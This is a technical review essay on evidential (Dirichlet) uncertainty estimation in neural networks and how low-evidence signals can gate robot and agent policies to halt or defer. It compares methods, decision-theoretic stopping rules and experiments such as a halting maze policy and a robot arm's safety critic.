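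The test used photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. Each method declined to answer when the total variance of its Dirichlet exceeded a threshold set on separate data to allow about 10% errors. The ensemble answered 70% of the test images, with 89.9% accuracy on those. Two evidential networks answered fewer images (56% and 63%) but were slightly more accurate on them (91.4% and 91.3%).

This comparison is between 50 networks and one, so single softmax networks are a fairer match. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki also plotted results for 50 of these on what appears to be the same medical dataset. At a 10% error rate, their coverage ranged from 56.4% to 69.3%. One evidential network is within that range at 63.3%, and the other is just below it at 55.8%. Much of the ensemble's advantage therefore probably comes from its size and is weak evidence against Dirichlet outputs.

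Evidential training can also fail. In one run on CIFAR-100, Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki did not phase in the penalty, and accuracy fell to 1%, which is chance, while the average strength grew to about 10 million. A gate on vacuity would have let this network act on every input. Softmax training has no comparable runaway growth, because each logit's gradient lies between −1 and 1.

### Far from all the data

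In image benchmarks, it is unclear how far an input is from the training data. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, controlled this distance by generating points on a plane. The points belonged to two overlapping classes, and most were within 20 or 30 units of the centre. The methods were trained on 250 to 10,000 points and then classified new points, some about 100 units away and others up to 1,000.

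The four neural-network methods were an evidential network, Monte Carlo dropout and two kinds of ensemble. None reliably became more uncertain far from the data. Most gave one class a probability of almost 1 there, with uncertainty near zero. With more training data, the evidential network's average uncertainty on familiar points rose, while the other methods' fell or stayed constant.

Grefsrud and colleagues suggest that the networks' ReLU units are a likely cause. A ReLU network becomes linear far enough from the data, so its logits usually keep growing with distance and its softmax probabilities approach 0 or 1. If evidence grows with the logits, distance alone can produce high evidence, as with the failed sensor earlier. Replacing ReLU with tanh, which has an upper and a lower limit, helped only sometimes.

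In a further test, Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes the same distribution. Some settings of the evidential network correctly returned probabilities of 0.5 far from the data, but their uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation of the class probability, was still close to zero. With a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.01 requires a strength of about 2,500. The network's output therefore represented a lot of evidence for an even split where there was no training data, which is the error that a Dirichlet output should prevent.

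A Gaussian process, which has an explicit measure of similarity, gave probabilities near 0.5 and high uncertainty far from the training data in the main tests. When the two classes were identical, however, its uncertainty also fell to almost zero. The ensembles' failure matters too, because they look dependable on the image benchmarks. Networks of the same kind can all extrapolate in the same direction, so they can agree even where they have no evidence.

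### Language models

Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) make the most direct comparison for language models in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*. They used Mistral 7B to classify texts. To build their main "teacher", they asked the model the same question with 10 to 20 different prompts and combined the answers. They then trained two "students" to reproduce the teacher's predictions in a single pass.

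The softmax student learned only the teacher's average probabilities, while the Dirichlet student learned from the teacher's separate predictions for each prompt, so its training target included how much those predictions varied. This avoids the basic problem with evidential losses, which is that a single label carries no information about uncertainty. Both students took almost the same time per text, and the Dirichlet student was 11 to 36 times faster than the teacher.

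The students learned to judge whether Amazon product reviews were positive or negative. Nemani and colleagues then measured how well several scores separated these reviews from other texts. The table shows AUROC.

| Unfamiliar texts | Teacher, entropy | Softmax student, entropy | Dirichlet student, entropy | Dirichlet student, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 40 | 45 | 82 | 82 |
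| YouTube comments | 86 | 92 | 96 | 90 |
| Yahoo questions | 90 | 83 | 100 | 95 |

The Dirichlet student does much better on film reviews. The perfect score on Yahoo questions is weaker evidence, because that task has ten classes instead of two, which alone allows much higher entropy.

The last two columns compare entropy, which depends only on the mean probabilities, with mutual information, which depends mainly on the strength. Entropy does at least as well on every dataset, so the strength does not explain why the Dirichlet student is better. The teacher cannot explain the gain on film reviews either, because its own score there was below chance. Nemani and colleagues attribute the improvement to side effects of the training, such as early stopping and a regularising effect of the Dirichlet.

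The results for calibration on familiar texts are mixed. With the teacher that combined prompts, the Dirichlet student's predicted probabilities were closer to its actual accuracy than the softmax student's were on three of four datasets. With another teacher, which sampled variations of the model's weights, the softmax student did better on three of four. Nemani and colleagues also gave every input the same strength, so that strength carried no information about the input. In single runs, this improved calibration on two of the four datasets, so good calibration does not show that a network has learned a useful strength.

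In these experiments the model chooses between a few labels, whereas a language model chooses the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The standard prior already has a lot of weight with 100 classes, and it has far more with a vocabulary this large. With 50,000 tokens and 10,000 units of evidence for one of them, that token's probability is only 0.17 and the vacuity is 0.83.

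Evidence about the next token also differs from evidence about a fact. A model asked where a person was born could begin its answer with the city, with "In" or with the person's name, so it may spread its probability over these openings even if it reliably names the right city. Millions of training sentences may also support the word "in" after "was born", even if none of them mentions this person. A token count would measure how familiar the wording is, which can be high even when there is no evidence for the fact.

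Semantic entropy, which Hofman and colleagues include in their library, measures variation in meaning instead. The model answers the same question several times, a second model groups the answers by meaning, and the score is the entropy over the groups. If four of ten answers are "Paris", three are "In Paris" and three are "It was Paris", the entropy over wordings is 1.09, but the entropy over meanings is zero. The method requires several complete answers per question, and a model that consistently repeats the same false answer also scores zero.

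For a robot, evidence should be assessed for the whole action. A policy built on a language model may output each movement as a series of tokens, each with its own distribution. The evidence for every token can then be strong even if the demonstrations never contained the whole movement in a similar situation.

### Form, penalty or features?

The Dirichlet form explains little of the performance. A softmax network can have the same form, averaging the loss over a Dirichlet did not help in the speech test, and the Dirichlet student's best score was computed from its mean probabilities alone. The form matters when the training target contains real variation, as in the fitted ensemble, but the information then comes from the ensemble's many models.

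The penalty has a clearer effect. It made vacuity far more useful for finding mistakes, although entropy from an ordinary softmax network remained better.

Features seem to matter more for unfamiliar inputs, as Carlotti and colleagues' results also suggested. In Ray's study, the Mahalanobis distance averaged only 67.9 when computed from the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. Ray's method combines an early and a late layer, scales the features to equal length, and then feeds the Mahalanobis distance and two other scores into a small extra network. This method averaged 94.8.

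Part of that gain has other causes. Ray trained the extra network on house numbers and noise, and the test used different images of the same two kinds. The underlying classifier was also more accurate, at 93.1% against 87.1%. But the method scored 90.8 on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which were not used in training, compared with 87.8 for the ensemble. Leaving out the early layer lowered the average from 94.8 to 92.7.

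Features that help detect unfamiliar inputs on one dataset may fail on another. In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, a density fitted to a softmax network's features had the best score on far images for CIFAR-10 in the table above, but did much worse than plain softmax on near images for ImageNet. A Posterior Network, which also relies on feature density, did worse still, perhaps because it has to learn its features and density together.

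How a score is computed from a trained model can also matter. Hofman and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest probability that any of the ten networks in their CIFAR-10 ensemble gave each class. A score based on these ranges reached 95.2 on far images without further training, compared with 92.8 for the usual measure of disagreement.

If a policy must run on a robot in a single pass, it therefore makes sense to start with its existing softmax network and try entropy, energy and a feature distance as signals that an input is unfamiliar. A Dirichlet head should replace the softmax output only if it detects the robot's own unfamiliar situations better without making the policy's ordinary actions worse.

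## When should low evidence make a policy stop?

A designer with a usable signal must still choose the value at which the robot stops. A robot that halts at every corner is useless, so this threshold should depend on how bad a mistake would be compared with stopping.

### A threshold from two costs

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes an optimal rule for pattern-recognition systems that can decline to answer. Suppose a wrong action has loss C, stopping has loss h, and the chosen action is right with probability p. Acting then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, which is lower than the loss from stopping when the chance of error, 1 − p, is below h/C. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* gives the general rule, to abstain whenever the expected loss of acting exceeds the loss from abstaining.

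If C = 100 and h = 5, the robot should act only when p is above 0.95. In a Dirichlet over four actions with all the evidence e on one action, that action has probability (1 + e)/(4 + e), which exceeds 0.95 when e is more than 56. With 100 actions, the standard prior raises the evidence needed to more than 1,880.

This rule already limits vacuity. If all the evidence supports one action, the chance of error is u × (K − 1)/K, and evidence for other actions can only increase it. With four actions, every output that passes the 0.95 test has a vacuity below 0.067, so adding a second test that stops the policy when vacuity exceeds 0.2 changes nothing. A vacuity threshold matters here only if it is below 0.067 or replaces the probability test.

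### Why use anything but the mean?

A serious objection to using vacuity is that it should not affect the choice between acting and stopping when the robot can't get more information. The loss from acting, C × (1 − p), is linear in p, so if p is uncertain, the average loss depends only on the mean of p. Howard concluded in *Uncertainty about Probability* (1988) that any decision made without further information must use this mean. For example, the Dirichlet parameters (9, 1, 1, 1) and (90, 10, 10, 10) both give the first action a mean probability of 0.75, so with C = 100, acting has an average loss of 25 in both cases. The robot should therefore stop in both cases if the loss from stopping is 5, and act in both if it is 30, despite the tenfold difference in vacuity.

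The objection is correct for a single choice with known losses and a trustworthy mean. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, reaches the same conclusion for an agent that maximises average utility, provided that its statistical model is valid. He also shows that if a fixed predictor is calibrated, treating its probabilities as true gives the best decisions possible from those probabilities alone, but only on average over all observations.

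That average can hide low accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a policy gives its top action a probability of 0.97 on a large set of inputs. The action is right 97% of the time on the nine in ten inputs that are familiar, and 60% of the time on the rest. Acting then has an average loss of 3 on familiar inputs and 40 on unfamiliar ones, or 6.7 overall. This is worse than always stopping, which has a loss of 5. If a signal perfectly identified the unfamiliar inputs, the policy could stop only on those and reduce the average loss to 3.2.

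This is a good reason to measure familiarity, but vacuity from the same Dirichlet would not help much. With four actions and a top probability of 0.97, vacuity cannot exceed 0.04 however unfamiliar the input is, whereas the top probability does not limit a distance between features.

Errors in the mean can also arise on familiar inputs. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained 100 softmax networks from different starting weights, and the networks' probabilities for the correct class of one photograph varied widely. Such a probability might therefore exceed a 0.95 threshold after one training run and fall below it after the next. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes different thresholds for different classes. A policy could use one threshold for left turns and another for right turns,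 but this would not correct an error that depends on how familiar the input is.

### What a stop can buy

Howard's conclusion applies to decisions made without further information, and stopping may provide some. Economists call the gain from such a delay quasi-option value, and there is no gain if the missing information can't be obtained. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost–benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that a government could convert to farmland. If the conversion is irreversible and the forest's value will become clearer, waiting can be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

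This gain depends on the amount of evidence, even when the mean is the same. The outputs (1, 1, 1, 1) and (26, 26, 26, 26) both give every action a probability of 0.25, so acting has an expected loss of 75. If the robot could first learn the true probabilities, the expected loss would fall by about 27 for the first output but only about 5 for the second. If it could learn which action is right, the expected loss would fall by 75 in both cases. Howard proves that, in general, knowing the outcome is worth at least as much as knowing its probability.

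Whether low evidence should make a policy stop depends on what happens after the stop. If the robot stops to collect more demonstrations, it should stop mainly where evidence is missing. If it hands over to a person who can see the right action, ambiguity is just as good a reason to stop. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule for the second case, in which the system defers when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. Asking may not be worthwhile if the expert would also have to guess.

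*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) likewise suggests that epistemic uncertainty may matter when a decision-maker can abstain and gather information. But the 27 and the 5 above are valid only if the trained Dirichlet describes real ignorance, and Bengs and colleagues object that it does not necessarily do so.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives uncertainty a similar role in a model of a robot that a human can switch off. The robot has an incentive to leave the switch working if it is unsure what the human wants and the human is reasonably rational.

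Asking for help is most valuable when mistakes are permanent. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low one. An agent that learns only by trying has no safe way to find out which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent ask a mentor when a state is unfamiliar and otherwise follow what it has learned. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero as the task gets longer.

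The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar two states are and that knowledge transfers between similar states. Progress can also be slow. The bound on the total shortfall grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the dimension of the state space. With ten dimensions, making the task a million times longer reduces the bound on the average shortfall per step by a little less than half. The earlier paper *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, without an assumption that the mentor's behaviour is learnable, any algorithm either keeps asking constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

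### Repeated choices and unknown odds

The spread also matters when the same uncertainty affects several decisions. Suppose ten robots with the same policy meet the same kind of obstacle, and each has the same unknown chance of crashing. Whether that chance follows a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (1, 1) for crashing and passing, or one with (50, 50), the expected number of crashes is five. But the probability that all ten robots crash is 1/11, or 9%, with (1, 1) and 0.15% with (50, 50). Someone who considers ten crashes more than ten times as bad as one should treat the two cases differently.

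One crash is also more informative in the first case. It raises the probability of the next crash from 0.5 to 0.67, but only to 0.505 in the second. Howard makes the same point about nuclear power plants, where one failure can significantly raise the probability we should assign to another.

Some decision rules penalise an option because its odds are unknown. Many people would rather bet on an urn known to be half black and half white than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. A cautious gate can do something similar by using the least favourable probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. In subjective logic, a simple version counts only the belief mass for an action and treats all the uncertainty mass as a chance of error. With four actions, passing the 0.95 test then requires 76 units of evidence instead of 56.

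Simeone describes a stricter rule based on real counts. The agent considers every distribution within a certain distance of the observed frequencies and chooses the action with the best worst case. He gives a formula for setting the distance so that these distributions include the true one with a chosen probability. With four actions, a 95% guarantee and identical observations, the robot would need 1,154 observations before acting, about twenty times as many as under Chow's rule. This kind of guarantee would not hold for evidence that a network outputs without counting anything.

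In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that plans for the worst world model in a plausible set and sometimes defers to a mentor. If the set is large enough and the agent's models satisfy an assumption, then with high probability the agent avoids causing unprecedented events. The agent is idealised, so the result shows what caution can achieve in principle.

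### An obstacle with two open sides

Suppose a robot faces an obstacle that experts have passed 50 times on the left and 50 times on the right. Its Dirichlet output for moving left, right, forwards and backwards is (51, 51, 1, 1), so the highest probability is 0.49 and vacuity is 0.04. A gate that requires a probability of 0.95 halts the robot. A gate that halts it only when vacuity exceeds 0.2 lets it pass, which is the better outcome here.

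The probability gate fails because it counts any difference from the expert as an error. If the expert went right, going left counts as an error even though it is equally safe. A designer who knew that both sides were open could add their probabilities, and the total of 0.98 would pass the test. But the output alone is not enough to determine which gate is correct, because a network without memory could produce the same output at the final wall of Huang's maze, where only one turn is correct and the sign is out of view. There the vacuity gate would let the robot take the wrong turn half the time.

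*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) proposes a rule based on regret, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The predictor abstains when its expected regret exceeds the loss for abstaining. If an error has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has none, the expected regret is the average of the highest true probability, minus the highest mean probability. The table compares this rule with the other two, using a loss of 100 for an error and 5 for stopping.

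| α | Expected cost of acting | Expected regret | Vacuity | Chow's rule | Regret rule | Vacuity above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 75 | 27 | 1 | stop | stop | stop |
| (51, 51, 1, 1) | 51 | 3.9 | 0.04 | stop | act | act |
| (9, 1, 1, 1) | 25 | 0.05 | 0.33 | stop | act | stop |
| (90, 10, 10, 10) | 25 | almost 0 | 0.03 | stop | act | act |
| (58, 1, 1, 1) | 4.9 | almost 0 | 0.07 | act | act | act |

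The regret rule lets the robot pass the obstacle, but it also lets it act at (9, 1, 1, 1), where evidence is scarce. Knowing the true probabilities would rarely change the robot's choice there, so regret isn't the same as vacuity. Regret also doesn't account for the possibility that stopping would avoid the error, because it compares the robot with a better-informed agent that must act too. At (9, 1, 1, 1) the robot acts with an expected loss of 25, when stopping would incur a loss of 5.

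Franc and Paplham tested their rule on simulated curves, where they could calculate every quantity exactly. Over 3,000 trials, it gave the lowest regret at every size of training set. With little data, a rule based on the total expected loss did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic. Their results diverged as data accumulated and only noise remained. The test shows that the rule works when the uncertainty estimates are correct, but it is hard to get correct estimates from a neural network.

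Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, combine the two approaches. They look for the gate that accepts the most inputs while keeping both the average loss and the average regret below set limits. They prove that the best gate compares a threshold with

(1 − λ) × aleatoric part + λ × epistemic part,

where λ is between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 this is Chow's rule and at 1 it is the regret rule. Lack of knowledge therefore never counts for less than noise.

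The theorem uses the true values of both parts, and current estimates are a poor substitute. Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods, including evidential networks, on images that many people had labelled. On most datasets, ranking the images by loss or by regret gave similar results, so separate estimates could make little difference. On two datasets where the rankings clearly differed, combining a method's two estimates brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than using the better estimate alone. Training data from several experts with different habits may resemble those two datasets more than the others.

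A designer who wants to limit regret can't assume that the method best at detecting unfamiliar images will do it. On CIFAR-10 images with about fifty labels each, the correlation between how methods ranked at detecting unfamiliar images and how they ranked at identifying regret was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar to the familiar ones and 0.04 when they were very different.

### Predicted risk and missing evidence

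An action can be unsafe even if a policy perfectly estimates what experts would do. If experts always drove straight across a bridge, the policy can give "straight on" a probability of 0.99 with ample evidence. If the robot now carries twice the load, that probability stays the same unless the load is one of the policy's inputs. Experts also make mistakes, and a policy that imitates them accurately will reproduce those mistakes with high confidence.

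For this reason, some gates, like ThriftyDAgger's, combine missing evidence with predicted risk, such as the probability of a collision in the next two seconds, and respond if either one is too high. A risk predictor may correctly detect that a robot is approaching a familiar staircase too fast, when the evidence signal would not trigger a response. But the risk predictor usually learns from data too, so its output for an unfamiliar object can be arbitrarily low. The evidence signal is meant to catch such cases, but both signals may fail together if they use the same features and those features don't capture the object.

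If each signal raises a false alarm on 1% of steps, a gate that stops on either one can raise false alarms on up to 2%. A weighted sum like the one in the theorem would instead allow a very familiar scene to offset a high risk of collision. This offset makes sense if both numbers measure parts of the same expected loss, but not if one is a collision probability and the other is a distance between features.

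Another approach makes the action more cautious when evidence is low. Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues, in *Misclassification Risk and Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Classifiers*, keep the total prior weight at K but let the network shift it towards classes that do less harm when predicted wrongly. Suppose one of four actions is "slow down", and the prior is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 3.7) instead of (1, 1, 1, 1). With no evidence, "slow down" gets a probability of 0.93. With 100 units of evidence for the first action, that action gets 0.96, and the prior hardly matters. The choice still depends only on the mean, so it is compatible with Howard's argument.

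In their test on CIFAR-10, the misclassification cost was set at 1 for confusing two animals or two vehicles, 10 for mistaking an animal for a vehicle, and 50 for the reverse. The network with the adjusted prior had a misclassification cost of 3.5, compared with 6.1 for a standard evidential network and 4.7 for a softmax network trained with the same costs. *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to pre-trained classifiers. The network computes the adjusted prior from the input, so an unfamiliar input could shift the prior towards an action with a high misclassification cost. A designer could avoid this by fixing the prior in advance.

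### From one decision to a whole episode

A robot that makes ten decisions per second makes 300 in half a minute. If its gate raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar steps, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false halt is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. To keep that chance at 5%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.017% per step, or one step in 5,800. Setting a threshold for such a rare event takes a lot of held-out data.

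Mistakes add up in the same way. A gate that allows a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step allows a 95% chance of at least one such error over 300 independent steps. If any error ends the task, the designer should compare h/C with the chance of error over the rest of the episode. For a small steering error that the robot can correct later, C should be much less than 100.

The penalties for errors and stops also change during a task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that deferring is most useful before the agent commits itself and may become less useful as side effects accumulate. A robot arm might need a probability of only 0.5 to move through empty space, where the penalty is 10 for an error and 5 for a stop, but 0.95 just before it pours a liquid.

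In practice, successive observations are similar, so false alarms are not independent. If a signal stayed either above or below the threshold for an entire episode, a 1% false-alarm rate per step would also mean a 1% rate per episode. The per-episode rate for a real robot is somewhere between this and the rate for independent steps, and measuring it requires tests on whole episodes.

A persistence rule stops the robot only after several consecutive alarms. If false alarms occur independently at 1% of steps, requiring two in a row reduces the chance of a false halt in 300 steps from 95% to about 3%, and requiring three reduces it to 0.03%. The rule filters out isolated false alarms, but it does little about a shadow that triggers twenty in a row.

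Requiring three alarms in a row also delays real stops by at least two steps. At ten steps per second, a robot moving at one metre per second travels another 20 centimetres in that time. The delay is longer if the signal is weak. If an unfamiliar object triggers an alarm on half of the steps, independently, the first alarm takes two steps on average, but three in a row take 14. Requiring three alarms in any five steps instead tolerates a missed alarm, and the chance of a false halt is still only about 0.2%.

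A running average has a similar effect but responds faster to large changes. Suppose the gate adds 80% of the previous average to 20% of the current vacuity and stops the robot when the result exceeds 0.4. If vacuity jumps from 0.05 to 0.9 and stays there, the robot stops at the third step. If it rises only to 0.5, the robot stops at the seventh.

When vacuity hovers around a single threshold, the robot can stop and start repeatedly. Separate thresholds for stopping and resuming prevent this. For example, the robot might stop when vacuity exceeds 0.2 and resume only when it falls below 0.1, which delays the restart but not the stop. If the robot stands still in front of a stationary object, its observations may never change and vacuity may never fall. The robot will then wait forever unless a person intervenes or the fallback includes a way to get a new view.

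## What happened when policies stopped or changed course on such signals?

Most of the tests described so far scored classifiers on fixed sets of images, recordings or texts, where declining to answer has no effect on what comes next. Three studies from 2026 let an evidential signal change what an agent does. In one, a maze policy halts; in another, a robot arm switches to a recovery policy; and in the third, an agent turns back from a part of a maze that its world model cannot predict.

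Standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which train an agent by trial and error using rewards, make the agent act at every time step, however unsure it is. An earlier design, from 2018, added a module that accumulates evidence for each action over successive observations, and the agent does nothing until one action is far enough ahead. On a simple guessing game, it came close to the best possible play and far outperformed recurrent networks that had to act at every step. Waiting is useful when observations are noisy, because further observations add information. It helps less with an obstacle that was absent from the training data, because a second look gives the same unfamiliar view.

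In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) proposed that such an agent's epistemic uncertainty should fall as it trains longer in one environment and be higher in very different ones. An agent that explores by sampling from its epistemic uncertainty should also learn faster, and cope better with new environments, than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty. They combined four methods of estimating uncertainty with a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action. In their summary, only evidential networks have all of these properties. Shen and colleagues later found that the uncertainty of classifiers with standard evidential losses hardly changed with more data, which casts doubt on the first property, at least for those classifiers.

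Charpentier and colleagues add that no agent can do well in every new environment, so an agent's uncertainty should be high in the ones where it does badly. A stop signal should likewise trigger in the environments where the policy does badly.

### A maze policy that halts

The softmax policy that crashed in Huang's maze had an evidential counterpart with the same image-processing layers and memory. A router in the evidential policy picks one of two "experts", one meant for corridors and one for turns. Each expert is a single layer that outputs evidence for the four moves, and the policy adds this evidence to a starting vector of (1, 1, 1, 1). If the differential entropy of the result is still above −4.5, a second expert adds more evidence. The policy halts if the final strength is below 10, which for four moves means a vacuity above 0.4.

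| Policy | Success in familiar mazes | Halts at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no memory | 64.7% | 0% |
| Softmax, memory | 100% | 0% |
| Evidential, no memory | 65.3% | 100% |
| Evidential, memory | 100% | 100% |

The evidential output did not reduce success in familiar mazes, and both evidential policies halted every time. Of the three studies, only this one uses the Dirichlet strength of a policy's own output to decide whether the policy acts, so it is the most direct test of the idea.

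The contrast in the last column is weaker than it looks. Huang's appendix specifies a halting threshold for the evidential policies but none for the softmax policies, so the softmax policies were certain to score 0%.

A simple threshold on the probabilities might have worked just as well. At the obstacle, the evidential policy with memory had a strength of 8.39, which corresponds to 4.39 units of evidence and a vacuity of 0.48. Even if all that evidence favoured one move, that move's mean probability would be 5.39/8.39 = 0.64. At a familiar turn that Huang traces in detail, the correct move had 28.3 units of evidence and the others had none, which gives the correct move a probability of 0.91. A gate that required a probability of 0.8 would have halted the policy at the obstacle and let it make the turn, without using the strength. Huang reports the softmax policy's moves but not their probabilities,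 so we can't tell whether the same gate would have stopped that policy.

False halts matter as much as correct ones. Huang gives no rate for them, but we can infer that the policy with memory would not have halted in any of the familiar mazes. It never needed a second expert there, so its entropy was below −4.5 at every step. With four moves and parameters of at least 1, entropy that low requires a strength above 12, which is above the halting threshold of 10.

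However, the obstacle test used a different entropy threshold, which the appendix gives as −0.5 for what it calls a single trace with the obstacle. Even a flat Dirichlet over four moves has a lower entropy than that, so the policy always stops after one expert. At a strength of 8.39, the entropy cannot be lower than about −3.4, so with the threshold used in the familiar mazes, the policy would have gone on to a second expert, and more evidence can only raise the strength.

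The experts use softplus, which turns a score of zero into 0.69 units of evidence. With a score of zero for every move, the second expert would have added 2.8 units and brought the strength to 11.2, and the policy would have moved. The real scores may have been lower, and it is unclear which setting produced the 100% in the table, but the margin is small enough for the choice of setting to matter.

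Softplus also prevents this policy from ever reaching the zero-evidence state. One expert with all its scores at zero already gives a strength of 6.8 and a vacuity of 0.59. The same effect probably explains a failure in Huang's language experiment, where a similar network predicted the next word from a vocabulary of 65 tokens and never abstained. The network was set to abstain when the strength fell below 97.5, but a single expert with all its scores at zero would have a strength of 110, so it could abstain only if most scores were well below zero. Huang instead attributes the failure to the tiny vocabulary.

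Huang attributes the low evidence for the obstacle to a layer that normalises the features and to weight decay, which shrank the unused weights of the obstacle's input channel to zero. Huang also reports that without such measures the evidence for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped. But with those weights at zero, the policy responds only to the rest of the frame, and an otherwise ordinary corridor should have produced plenty of evidence for going straight on. The low evidence suggests that the test frame also lacked the features of an ordinary corridor. A real robot is more likely to meet a strange object in a corridor that otherwise looks normal, and there the same weight decay could hide the object from the policy.

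About 17.5% of the familiar frames show the final wall, where the policy without memory has no information about which way to turn. This policy used 1.18 experts on average, which is consistent with using a second expert only at those walls, so the entropy rule seems to have picked out the ambiguous states. The policy must still have moved there, because halting at every wall would have cut its success to about 30%. Either the halting rule was off during that test, or it let the policy continue at the one place where it turned the wrong way half the time.

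All the frames are synthetic, and each sequence is fixed in advance, so a move never changes what the policy observes next. A "crash" means the policy chose a move in front of the obstacle, and a "halt" means the strength was below 10. The experiment can't show whether an agent that halts would reach its goal.

### A robot arm with a safety critic

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) applied an evidential gate to robots that were still learning their tasks. A robot that learns by trial and error will sometimes try something harmful, so the system checks each action before the robot executes it. A network called a safety critic estimates the risk, which is the probability that the action will lead to a safety violation, with later violations counting for less. If the risk or the critic's uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over and moves the robot somewhere safer.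 The recovery policy learned from 150 to 200 demonstrations per task, in which a person steered the robot away from a near-failure.

The critic has to predict a continuous number, so its output is a Normal–Inverse–Gamma distribution instead of a Dirichlet. Shithil and Liu convert the target risk to log-odds, which can take any value, and treat the result, z, as a draw from a bell curve whose mean and variance are unknown. A Normal–Inverse–Gamma distribution describes what is known about that mean and variance, just as a Dirichlet describes what is known about a set of probabilities. The network outputs four numbers:

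- m is the best estimate of the mean.
- ν is the number of imaginary observations behind that estimate, so it plays the role of the Dirichlet strength.
- a and b describe the variance of the bell curve, which has an expected value of b/(a − 1).

The epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the unknown mean,

b / (ν × (a − 1)),

which is the expected noise divided by the number of imaginary observations. Suppose m is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%, and a = 3 and b = 2, so that the expected noise is 1. With ν = 2 the epistemic uncertainty is 0.5, and with ν = 20 it is 0.05. On one of the tasks the uncertainty threshold was 0.45, so the recovery policy would take over in the first case and not in the second, although the predicted risk is the same.

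This distribution has the same weakness as the Dirichlet. ν and b affect its fit to the targets only through b × (1 + ν)/ν. For a = 3, the outputs ν = 2, b = 2 and ν = 20, b = 2.86 fit any data equally well, but their epistemic uncertainties are 0.5 and 0.07. The loss distinguishes them only by a penalty, which multiplies the size of the prediction error by 2ν + a and so favours a small ν whenever the prediction is off. Nothing in this loss guarantees that ν reflects how much relevant data the critic has seen.

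Shithil and Liu tested this directly. They recorded 200 trajectories in which the arm got stuck in the same narrow gap between two connectors, and trained critics from scratch on 10%, 50% or all of them, three times each. On 50 further trajectories from the same gap, epistemic uncertainty was lower with more training data throughout the 100 steps before the arm got stuck. Because the critics were trained separately, this is better evidence than the single run in which the Lucid World Model's vacuity fell. The test covers only one kind of situation, though, and the largest difference is between 20 trajectories and 200. It does not show what the critic outputs for a situation absent from its training data.

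The gate was tested on three tasks. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. In the other, it had to carry a nut to a peg. In the third task, a real arm had to plug a USB connector into a slot on a motherboard without entering forbidden zones or pressing too hard. Each method had five training runs per simulated task and three three-hour sessions on the real arm. The table shows the final policy's success rate and the average number of unsafe events during training.

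| Method | Blocks, success | Blocks, unsafe | Nut, success | Nut, unsafe | USB, success | USB, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery policy | 67% | 270 | 52% | 450 | 71% | 56 |
| Ordinary critic, risk only | 75% | 220 | 61% | 358 | 68% | 35 |
| Evidential critic, risk only | 77% | 234 | 63% | 360 | 66% | 32 |
| Evidential critic, risk or uncertainty | 81% | 154 | 67% | 310 | 83% | 15 |

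The full system had the fewest unsafe events and the highest success on every task. Compared with the ordinary critic, which estimates risk but not the uncertainty of that estimate, it reduced unsafe events by 57% on the USB task, 30% on the blocks and 13% on the nut.

The two middle rows are almost the same, so evidential training did not make the risk estimate more useful for preventing accidents. The improvement came from also letting uncertainty trigger the recovery policy, which reduced total unsafe events across the three tasks from 626 to 479, or by 23.5%.

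Uncertainty was a poor trigger on its own. Shithil and Liu report that the combined gate had 31.1% fewer unsafe events than a gate on uncertainty alone, which implies about 695 events for the uncertainty gate, compared with 626 for risk alone. This fits the case for responding to either signal.

Part of the gain could come from intervening more often, and a lower risk threshold might have prevented some of the same accidents. Higher success on all three tasks suggests that the extra interventions did not come only from general caution, but a comparison at equal intervention rates would be needed to confirm this. Moving both thresholds by 20% changed success by less than 9 percentage points on every task, but Shithil and Liu do not report how it affected unsafe events.

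The gain also did not depend on one particular recovery movement. In separate tests on the USB task, adding the uncertainty trigger cut unsafe events from 32 to 16 when the recovery was backing off after hitting something, and from 33 to 15 when it was getting free after becoming stuck.

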